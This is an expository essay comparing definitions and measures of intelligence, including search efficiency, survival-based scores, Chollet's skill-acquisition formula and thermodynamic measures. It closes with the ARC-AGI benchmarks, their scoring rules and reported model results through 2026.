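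Their simplest biological case is an amoeba following a chemical trail to food about ten cell lengths away. The amoeba gets there in about 100 seconds, whereas one moving at random would need 15,000 to 20,000, so *K* is about 2.2. Another standard random-walk formula halves the estimate for random movement, which lowers *K* by only 0.3.

The flatworm calculation is much less reliable. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm must change exactly ten of the 2,700 genes that responded to barium, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms needed 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21. The table repeats the calculation with the 132 genes in the newer study and with all the gene sequences in the older one.

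| Genes to choose from | Combinations of ten | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8 |
| 2,700 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21 |
| 138,026 | 6.9 × 10⁴⁴ | 38 |

The newer study analysed whole worms instead of heads and used a different list of genes, so its figure of 132 does not correct the earlier 2,700. But the worm's score changes by 30 points depending on which genes the blind search may use, and nobody knows which choice is right. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million did, *K* would fall by about six. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to compare amoebas, flatworms and brains on one scale, but for now *K* is more useful for comparing agents in the same space, because they are all measured against the same blind search.

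### Does everything navigate?

If a ball rolling into a valley is navigating because it moves through a space of states and comes to rest in one of them, then "navigation" may just redescribe any process that settles into some state. Fields and Levin are open to this objection because they say their mathematics applies to all physical systems. It treats any system that persists as if it were reducing errors in its predictions about its surroundings, and they mention that other researchers have modelled the global climate this way.

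*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) gives the examples of a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, which can all stay in a stable state or return to it. If an observer can call any such state a goal, the concept of a goal no longer distinguishes organisms from nonliving systems such as hurricanes.

James's definition helps distinguish the ball from a competent navigator. If someone builds a wall across the slope, the ball stops against it, whereas the navigator looks for a way round. Fields and Levin add that a claim about a system's goal is a hypothesis, which observers should judge by how well it helps them predict and control the system. The claim that the ball wants to reach the valley floor doesn't help them predict anything they couldn't already predict from gravity.

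The search score is less helpful here. The ball reaches the bottom faster than a random walk would, so *K* is above zero. But if we treat gravity as part of the space, the random searcher rolls downhill too and *K* drops to zero. The score depends on where we draw the line between the ball and the hill, which the formula doesn't specify. The navigational account therefore needs the test with obstacles as well as the description, because almost anything fits the description alone.

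### Navigation in artificial systems

In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026), Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, including Levin and Fields, extend the framework to AI. They argue that a learning system has to build the space it moves through and revise that space as it learns, which they call "remapping". For example, an animal's hippocampus forms a new map when the animal enters an unfamiliar place.

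AI systems build maps called embeddings, which represent each word or image as a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. In a language model, each layer adjusts a word's position to fit the words around it. In a sentence about a tired animal, the position of "it" shifts to reflect both "animal" and "tired". Hartl and colleagues see this as both remapping and navigation.

Hartl and colleagues' clearest case is the diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. Developers train it by adding noise to pictures and having it estimate what to remove. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it reaches a plausible image. Hartl and colleagues compare this process with an embryo developing its shape. They also describe language-model agents that compare the task with the results of their actions so far before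 choosing the next step.

Hartl and colleagues draw these parallels without testing whether a system that remaps more also solves more problems. The objection about the ball applies here too, because "reducing errors step by step" describes many ordinary calculations. They acknowledge one important difference: a standard language model has a fixed structure and rebuilds its internal representations each time it produces a word, whereas an animal keeps its new map.

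The same obstacle test could make the comparison more informative. Testers could damage a half-finished image, or take away a tool an agent was using, and see whether the system still reached its goal. Some small artificial systems already do well at this. For example, neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all run the same small neural network, can learn to grow a pattern from one cell and rebuild it after damage.

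### Navigating and surviving

The argument so far relies only on the weaker claim of the navigational account, that navigation towards preferred states is the general form of intelligence. The stronger claim is that intelligence is the ability to survive. The two claims lead to different judgements of a chess program, which navigates well but has no life to preserve. They also lead to different judgements of a person who knowingly dies to save a child, since the person may have planned the rescue brilliantly but did not survive it.

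Bacteria are a problem for the stronger claim because they have survived for billions of years without seeming intelligent. Pezzulo and Levin reply by grading organisms by the size, in space and time, of the goals they can pursue, which they call the "cognitive light cone". A bacterium's goals extend only to the sugar concentration around it, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices over the next century. This ranking is sensible, but it measures the reach of an organism's goals instead of how well it survives, so it supports the weaker claim.

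Viruses are even harder to fit in because they persist by using the machinery of the cells they infect. López-Díaz and Gershenson put "host-dependent replicators", a description that fits viruses, on a side branch of their scheme. They hold that an organism is autonomous only if it produces and maintains the structures it needs to persist. On that view, a virus can persist indefinitely without being an agent, so persistence can't be what makes something intelligent.

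Supporters of the stronger claim could answer that what counts is how a species survives. A population of bacteria may survive a new drug because one cell in a billion happens to resist it, but the deaths of all the others count as an enormous number of failures.

### The Survival Game

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a measure. It imagines the members of a species entering a room one at a time to answer the same question. Each member who answers wrongly vanishes. The species passes if any member answers correctly, and the fewer members it loses before then, the more intelligent it is. In the Survival Game, a system's score on a task is therefore *X*, the number of failures before its first success.

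Because *X* varies from one question to another, Zhan and colleagues look at how quickly large values become rare. They compare the probability of *x* failures with 1/*x*^α, where a higher α means that long runs of failure are rarer. When α is 1.7, runs of 100 to 1,000 failures contribute about twice as much to the average as runs of 10 to 100, since 10^(2−1.7) ≈ 2. The next range contributes twice as much again, so the average has no limit. This gives three levels:

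| Level | α | Average failures | Variance | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Up to 2 | Infinite | Infinite | Most models for images, search, recommendation and language |
| Capable | 2 to 3 | Finite | Infinite | A simple neural network reading handwritten digits |
| Autonomous | Above 3 | Finite | Finite | An image-processing network came close on digits |

The best models for matching pictures to descriptions had an α of about 1.7 or less. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Zhan and colleagues projected that a language model would need 10²⁶ parameters (its adjustable numbers) to become Autonomous at general tasks. The chips to hold it would cost 40 million times the market value of Apple.

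The projection assumes that the relation between size and score would hold far beyond the models tested. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since improved AI systems in ways other than making them larger. The results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers could still apply the method to new systems, but the method itself also has problems.

The systems that Zhan and colleagues tested didn't learn from their mistakes. Each model scored all the possible answers, and the researchers counted how many it ranked above the correct one. The order of "attempts" was therefore fixed in advance, whereas an animal that hits a fence can change what it tries next. They also used a single reference answer for each question, which suits digits but not essays or proofs, where many answers may be right. They assume that the number of failures before the reference answer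 is proportional to the number before any correct answer, and say they have not verified this.

The infinities also need careful interpretation, because some tasks can't produce them. A program that reads digits has only ten answers to choose from, so it can fail at most nine times, and its average number of failures can't be infinite. For such a task, the levels describe only the slope of a curve.

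The game also gives no credit for questions that a system gets right on its first try. A model that answered 999 of 1,000 questions correctly could still be classed as Limited if it had no realistic chance of getting the last one right. Zhan and colleagues intend this, because rare failures matter most in tasks such as driving. This is a reasonable way to measure reliability without supervision, but it is a severe test of intelligence, since people also face questions they would never get right by guessing.

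### Learning without self-destruction

Nothing in the Survival Game puts the system itself at risk. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a measure that does take this into account, viability-corrected skill acquisition (VCSA). It adapts Chollet's efficiency measure by counting a gain in skill only while the learner stays in working order:

VCSA = ΔP_viable / (ε + Σ λⱼ C̃ⱼ)

ΔP_viable is the improvement in performance, adjusted for viability. The C̃ⱼ are the costs in data, energy, development and time, each divided by a reference amount so that they have no units. The weights λⱼ add up to 1, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

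Suppose two robots practise moving crates for a day, both at the reference cost, so the denominator is 1 if we ignore ε. Robot A improves by 40 points but stays within its safe limits for heat and battery charge only half the time. Robot B improves by 30 points and stays within them 90% of the time. If we multiply each gain by the share of time spent within the limits, A scores 20 and B scores 27, so B ranks higher although A learned more.

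López-Díaz and Gershenson call the formula a first approximation and ask testers to fix the weights in advance and publish each cost separately. Dividing each cost by a reference amount removes the need for a common unit, which Yudkowsky's ratio lacked, but testers still have to choose the reference amounts and the weights. They must also define what counts as viable, which is fairly easy for a cell or a robot. For a chatbot, they would have to invent a condition, such as staying within a memory limit, and meeting it would not show that the chatbot had anything to lose.

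### Does intelligence need goals of its own?

If all goals come from the need to stay alive, AI systems seem to have no goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish a thermostat, whose purpose comes from its designer or user, from an organism, whose parts sustain themselves by sustaining the whole. A cell dies if it fails to regulate itself, while a thermostat's failure to regulate a room matters only to its owner.

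Levin doubts that anyone can draw this line. People who say that only living things truly care about their goals disagree about whether fish or single cells do. Engineers can also combine living cells with robotic parts in any proportion, and Levin asks how many cells a robot would need before its goals became real.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid the question. We take what he called the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Someone playing Deep Blue does better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. The computer scientist Richard Sutton took up this view in his account of intelligence, in which a system has a goal, relative to an observer, if that observer understands it better through the outcomes it brings about than through its mechanism. A thermostat has a goal for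 its owner, who needs to know only that it keeps the room at 20 degrees, but not for an engineer repairing it, who needs to know about the wiring.

This makes goals a matter of explanation, but they aren't arbitrary, since an observer who assumed that Deep Blue was trying to lose would make bad predictions. Sometimes experimenters can even locate a goal inside a system and change it. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe flatworms in which a brief drug treatment had altered a pattern of voltages across the body. The worms still had one head and looked normal, but when experimenters cut them, the pieces grew two heads, and did so again after later cuts. The pattern evidently stored the body the worm would regrow if cut, not its current one. Chis-Ciure and Levin use this result to answer the philosopher Fred Adams, who objects that real cognition requires representations that can be wrong, and that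 "memory" in a cell is only a metaphor.

Even a thermostat has a stored target that others can rewrite, so having one is not enough to give a system a goal of its own. The remaining difference is what happens to the system when it misses the target, which seems to matter less for whether the system is intelligent than for whether it has interests. Suppose engineers make two identical route planners and wire one to destroy itself after a bad route. If both keep choosing the same routes, it would be strange to call one more intelligent.

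Goals do affect intelligence when a system has to choose them. Pezzulo and Levin extend James's definition to include finding new problems and setting new goals, which a fixed goal excludes. A system that can solve any problem it is given but never finds one for itself lacks an ability that people have. Testers can look for this ability without deciding whether the system is alive, by putting it in an unfamiliar environment with no instructions and seeing what it chooses to do.

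## Intelligence as efficient acquisition of new skills

Chollet's definition centres on how much knowledge and practice a system needed to become good at something, which a search score such as *K* does not account for.

### Buying skill

Chollet argues that developers can improve a system's skill at a task in two ways without making the system more intelligent. One is to build in knowledge. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans had worked out the general solution and written it into the program, so its results reflected his intelligence.

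The other way is to supply data. A table could store a good action for every situation in its practice data and, in a new situation, use the action for the most similar one. With enough data, this table could master any video game. More data would fill in gaps, but the table would be no better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's 100-plus characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. This shows that a system can be highly skilled without being very flexible. It leaves open whether training on data can ever produce flexibility, and Chollet allowed that later systems might generalise better.

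### The parts of the definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond its training. He presents this as a useful definition for AI research and accepts that others may be valid too.

The definition attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to the program it produces. During training, the learner meets situations from a task, receives feedback and generates a "skill program", such as one for playing a particular game. Testers then freeze the skill program and score it on new situations.

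The scope is the set of tasks that the testers care about and the learner can master. For each task, the testers choose a threshold θ, the level of skill at which they consider the task solved, and a weight ω for how much they value solving it. Chen objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning, whereas one student may learn quickly and then slow down at 90% mastery, where another speeds up. Chollet doesn't need this assumption, because he compares learners at a fixed threshold. But the choice of threshold can determine which student ranks higher, since the first may reach 80% sooner and the second may reach 99% sooner.

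The remaining parts measure information using Kolmogorov complexity, as universal intelligence does. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, K(S) is its length in bits. K(S | L) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can also use the contents of a learner L, so it is smaller if L already contains part of the solution.

Priors are the share of the solution that the learner contains before training starts. With L₀ for the learner at that point,

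priors = [K(S) − K(S | L₀)] / K(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts here, so a chess learner that also knows French history has hardly any more priors than one that doesn't.

Experience is how much relevant and new information the learner receives in training. At each step *t*, Chollet takes what an ideal learner in the same state could have found out about S from the new data *d*, and then adds up the steps:

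experience = Σ [K(S | Lₜ) − K(S | Lₜ, *d*ₜ)] / K(S)

If a fast learner has absorbed everything after ten lessons, another 90 on the same material add nothing to its total, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them.

Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution differs from the simplest program that fits the training examples. Suppose the examples are points on a line, with −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right, although it takes more space to write down. With F for the simplest program that fits the training examples,

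generalisation difficulty = K(S | F, L₀) / K(S)

The result is near 0 if F and the learner's built-in knowledge, L₀, already supply the solution, and near 1 if they barely help. Including L₀ stops developers from making a task look difficult when they have already built in the answer.

### The formula

For each task, Chollet multiplies skill by generalisation difficulty and divides by priors plus experience. He then averages over the tasks in the scope:

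intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

C is a curriculum (one possible course of training), and P(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to the threshold, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses about half its score.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a task has a 1,000-bit solution, a threshold of 90% accuracy and a weight of 1. Learners A and B both start with 100 bits of the solution and reach the threshold, A after 10,000 examples and B after three. An ideal learner could get up to 300 bits of the solution from any one example. B gets 300 bits from each of its three examples, so its experience is 3 × 300 / 1,000 = 0.9.

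A picks up less than a tenth of a bit from each example, so most of what the next one contains is still new to it. On average, an example could have taught A 250 bits (fewer than 300 because A lacks little by the end). Its experience is therefore 10,000 × 250 / 1,000 = 2,500. If generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both,

A: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 2,500) ≈ 0.00018

B: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.45

B scores 2,500 times as high as A for the same skill.

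Now suppose we discover that B's developers had built in 950 bits of the solution. B had only 50 bits to learn, and it took three examples even though each one contained all 50. If it learned them in equal steps, it lacked 50, then 33, then 17 bits, so its experience was about 0.1. Generalisation difficulty can't exceed 0.05, because B was missing only 5% of the solution. Its score is now at most 0.9 × 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 0.043.

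| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10,000 examples | 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.00018 |
| B, three examples | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B with 95% of the solution built in | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.043 |
| B with the whole solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B behaves the same way in the second and third rows, but its score falls by about nine tenths because of generalisation difficulty rather than the division by priors. If a learner wastes nothing, its priors and experience add up to about 1, whatever the split between them, because together they have to supply the whole solution. A wastes so much of its data that B still beats it easily unless B's developers build in practically everything.

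Something similar happens in real models. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without rewarding correct predictions of how to respond to check. When they restored that part of the training, the most advanced models reached the required level with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model of the same size needed, or 3.1–7.5% including the data used to restart training. To anyone who saw only this last stage, the models would seem to learn extremely fast.

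Marosi and Antal also trained the models on a scrambled version of the rule, which was just as hard for an untrained model to learn. The models already trained on chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Much of their speed in learning the real rule therefore came from existing knowledge of chess, which Chollet would count as priors.

### What nobody can compute

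Testers can choose the scope, thresholds and weights, and count examples. But priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) adds that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error.

As with universal intelligence, the result depends on the programming language. Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 1/100 in one language, and another language adds a million bits to every program. In the second language, the task's difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich accepts that people could agree on a sensible one. But Gurevich doubts that Chollet's approach rests on the mathematics, which serves more as inspiration.

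Chollet's practical advice avoids most of the calculation. He recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, reach the same threshold and start with similar priors. The system that needs less experience is then more intelligent. He suggests estimating a task's generalisation difficulty by how hard people find it.

### The priors that people share

If a fair comparison requires similar priors, testers need to know what people are born with. Chollet relies on the theory of core knowledge from developmental psychology, which describes four sets of innate assumptions:

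- **Objects.** Things hold together as they move, don't appear or vanish suddenly, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents.** Some objects have goals and pursue them efficiently. If one shape follows another across a screen, people assume a chase.
- **Number.** People can compare, add and subtract small quantities.
- **Geometry.** People have a sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside.

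A test built on these priors has to leave out everything people learn later, including language, arrows and the concept of a cat. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, made of coloured grids, follow this rule. He doesn't try to equalise innate strategies for learning, because he considers them part of the intelligence the test should measure.

The list of core knowledge systems is uncertain. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), later work has expanded it to six. If people bring more prior knowledge to a test than its designers assumed, the comparison will overstate how efficiently they learn. Chollet expects the tests to change as psychologists learn more.

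Restricting the priors also restricts the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that developers can't easily satisfy Chollet's definition by adding training data, but warns that a benchmark built around one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

### How general is human intelligence?

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. Human bodies can also do many things they didn't evolve for, such as playing basketball. But no amount of fitness would let a person live on Venus or at the bottom of the ocean.

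He thinks human minds are general in the same limited way. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or to solve puzzles in four dimensions. Given a few points on a map, they are good at finding the shortest route that visits them all, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Evolution gave people a talent for efficient navigation that doesn't carry over to a problem that looks almost the same.

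Chollet wants to measure intelligence over the tasks that people can learn, whereas Legg and Hutter measure it over every possible task. An AGI in Chollet's sense would learn any task that people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

### Achievement, expertise and intelligence

In *Defining intelligence* (2024), the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai also separate intelligence from skill, but they emphasise novelty more than efficiency. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking. They define artificial intelligence the same way, except that the system uses algorithms. "Maximal" refers to what someone can do at their best, which may be much more than they usually do.

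They use "achievement" for success in a particular field after teaching or practice, and "expertise" for mastery after very long practice. Most adults can repeat a list of about seven digits. Two college students who practised for about 250 hours reached 68 and 82 digits, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. The students had become experts at remembering digits, but other research found that training people on digits didn't improve their memory for letters. A digit test therefore measures expertise in these two students, but ability in someone who has never practised it.

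Gignac and Szodorai apply the same reasoning to AI. Developers often train systems on the material that a test covers, so a high score may reflect achievement. In 2024 they found better evidence for artificial achievement and expertise than for artificial intelligence, but the systems they considered were much weaker than those of late 2026.

One objection to Chollet's definition is that learning is only one of many human abilities. In one test, people see two lines for a few hundredths of a second and have to say which is longer. The task involves almost no learning, yet people who need less time to see the difference tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about 0.5.

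Part of this disagreement is about words. In the psychological model that Gignac and Szodorai use, "learning efficiency" means the time and effort needed to store information in long-term memory, such as when memorising people's names from their faces. Chollet includes working out the rule behind an unfamiliar task from a few examples, which psychologists would class mainly as reasoning. But his formula does not directly measure how quickly someone sees a difference between two lines.

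A larger difference appears when two systems both solve a new problem but one has much more relevant knowledge. Gignac and Szodorai would count both as successes if the problem was new to each, while Chollet would give more credit to the system that started with less knowledge. Gignac and Szodorai's test is easier to carry out because it requires only that the problem be new. But even that can be hard to establish for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

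### Can anyone count a language model's priors?

Chollet's formula requires a measure of how much of a solution a model already contains. A language model may have been trained on thousands of texts that help with a task without describing it, and nobody can measure how much they contribute in total. Chollet said that a test based on human priors should not be used for systems with more extensive knowledge. Taken strictly, this rules out most comparisons between people and today's language models.

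Testers can partly solve this problem by using tasks for which reading the internet is little help, since knowledge irrelevant to a task hardly counts as priors. They can also measure the effect of earlier training, as Marosi and Antal did by comparing trained models with untrained ones. That works for small models, but for the largest ones it would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run.

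*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Random noise has low epiplexity, even though it is hard to compress. The measure could help researchers compare how much different models have learned from their training data. But it doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, and Chollet's definition of priors depends on that relevance.

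Testers can therefore roughly compare two models with similar training, but comparing a language model with a child is much less certain. Even without an exact figure for priors, testers can tell that a model that has seen a million similar problems had more help than one that has seen none, though they may not know how much more.

### Energy and computation

Chollet's formula accounts for the information a learner uses but not the computation it performs on that information. Suppose two learners start with the same knowledge and solve a task from the same three examples. One finds the rule after trying ten possibilities, the other after trying a billion. They get the same score, although the second is closer to blind search.

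Chollet left this out deliberately. He lists computing power, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add to the formula, but thought information efficiency was the most useful for advancing AI at the time. He also points out that a learner that needs less information often saves energy and avoids danger, because it has to try fewer things. This is a good argument for animals and robots, since every attempt takes effort, but it is weaker for software that can test a billion ideas internally before it acts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has the same gap because it measures efficiency by the number of actions a system takes, and a system can use any amount of computation to choose each action.

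In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two measures that account for energy: how much structure a system learns about its environment per joule, and how much control it gains per joule. They caution that the results depend on the benchmark and on which energy use the tester counts, so the measures don't provide a universal scale.

### The expert who has stopped learning

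In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) describes a language model that reliably solves a certain kind of problem but, like the frozen route planner, can no longer learn. Ng considers the model intelligent in that field and treats the ability to learn new fields, which Chollet measures, as a separate dimension.

Under Chollet's formula the frozen expert scores zero. It can't learn new tasks, so they fall outside its scope, and the tasks it already performs have no generalisation difficulty because it contains their solutions. Chollet accepts this and compares a finished program to a written mathematical proof, whose ink and paper are not intelligent. But a frozen model can still answer questions nobody has asked before, which a sheet of paper can't, so the comparison fits a simple lookup table better than it fits Ng's example.

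In October 2026, Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, proposed a thermodynamic definition that gives the expert credit for what it has learned. It describes a system with three quantities:

- Useful structure, C, is the information inside the system that helps it predict or control whatever matters to its goal.
- Acquisition efficiency is the gain in useful structure divided by the energy lost as heat while learning, ΔC / W.
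- Adaptive reach is the system's average chance of success over a chosen range of environments.

When a system stops learning, ΔC is zero and so is its acquisition efficiency, but Djordjevic says this is "not zero intelligence". The system keeps its useful structure and adaptive reach.

Djordjevic illustrates this with three simple agents. In each round, one bit of information determines the correct action and another is irrelevant. The agents train for eight rounds. The table gives energy in multiples of the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit, and efficiency in useful bits per unit of energy.

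| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy | Efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memorises every case | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Memorises the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first two agents make no mistakes in training, so they would score the same on an ordinary test. In environments with more irrelevant information, the one that learned the rule always succeeds and the other succeeds about half the time. If engineers freeze the first agent, its efficiency drops to zero, but it keeps its useful bit and its reach of 1.00.

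The energy figures are assumed minimums rather than measurements. Djordjevic acknowledges that nobody has a general method for estimating useful structure in real systems. Someone also has to choose the goal and the range of environments.

The proposal answers the objections about energy and the finished expert, but it brings back Chollet's original problem. A developer could copy the rule into a new agent, giving it one useful bit and a reach of 1.00 without it having learned anything. Developers can build in useful structure just as they can build in skill, so testers who want to know whether a system can learn still have to measure its efficiency separately.

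## Does high performance come with efficient learning?

If systems that performed well always learned efficiently too, the behavioural account and Chollet's definition would usually rank systems in the same order, and it would hardly matter in practice whether researchers measured performance or learning efficiency. The two definitions differ on systems that perform well only because developers supplied the knowledge or the data. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to expose such systems. During 2026, the leading models went from almost total failure to almost total success on the newest of these tests.

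### The puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by mirroring it or recolouring some of its cells. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

In 2020 the winner of a public contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest entry had reached 53.5%. Late that year OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% at about $20 per puzzle and 87.5% at about $3,460 per puzzle.

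Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argued that o3's result came from trying a massive number of possible rules rather than from intelligence. Every rule combines operations from a small, finite set, and a solver can check a candidate rule against the example pairs before it answers, so with enough computing power it can keep trying until one fits. Most real problems don't allow this. For example, someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine has already spoilt the drink. Pfister and Jud also complained that the contests limited computing power during the test but not during training.

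They inferred o3's method from its costs and from Chollet's description of it as a search through possible programs. The costs fit their argument, since gaining the last 12 percentage points made each puzzle about 170 times as expensive. The argument explains the first 76 points less well. The 2020 winner also worked by trial and error but solved only a fifth of the puzzles, so o3 was probably much better at choosing which rules to try.

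ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its rules involve several steps, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second.

These scores are now weak evidence of efficient learning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and that Chollet co-founded, believes AI companies have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. As evidence, its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model still named the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

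### Games without instructions

Pfister and Jud proposed a test in ten unknown worlds, such as a simulated Mars, where a system would first have to find out how each world works. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, does something similar on a smaller scale. It has 135 games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or even how to win.

A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. In one game, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol several times to match a target. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned so far. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes an AI agent that writes programs to model the games.

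The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless. Like the puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, so they leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The designers also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 110 private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so practice on the public games should help little.

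Another problem was that random search could beat some of the early games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The preview contest's winning entry mostly guessed which actions would change the screen, and it used about 256,000 actions to complete 18 levels. For the final version, the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

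### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 counts every action that affects the game. It doesn't count reasoning or any other computation inside the model. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

For a level with a human baseline of ten actions, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives these results:

- An AI that takes 10 actions scores (10/10)² = 100%.
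- An AI that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%.
- An AI that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)² = 1%.

Without the square, the second and third AIs would score 50% and 10%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play clearly from much less efficient play. The third AI's result couldn't occur in official tests of the leading models, because testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. The lowest possible score for a completed level in those tests is therefore (1/5)² = 4%. ARC Prize also caps each level's score at 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for many bad levels.

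Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an AI completes the first three levels, taking the human number of actions on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%

A score based only on completing levels, with the same weights, would be 6/15 = 40%. A system can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low on ARC-AGI-3. A forum user, momom2, complained that the formula penalizes anything below human level so heavily that it is almost a yes-or-no test.

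### Which humans?

The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. By late April, ARC Prize had changed it to the median player among those who completed the level. If the number of players is even, ARC Prize uses the less efficient of the middle two. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky choice early in a level could otherwise ruin a good player's score. Together, this change and a higher ceiling for each level raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

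ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. It tested 458 members of the public and released the results for the 25 public games. All ten players reached the end of one game, but only two of 14 reached the end of another. Across the 25 games, players reached the end in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. An AI that scores 100% has therefore matched the typical successful player on every game, which very few individuals would manage.

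### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The next generation did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. The models often noticed what an action did without working out how it helped them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did. It never found the real rule, which the second level required. In this case, high performance on the first level did not mean that the model had learned the game, and a tester who stopped there would have missed this.

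Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the 55 games it uses for commercial models. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

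| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
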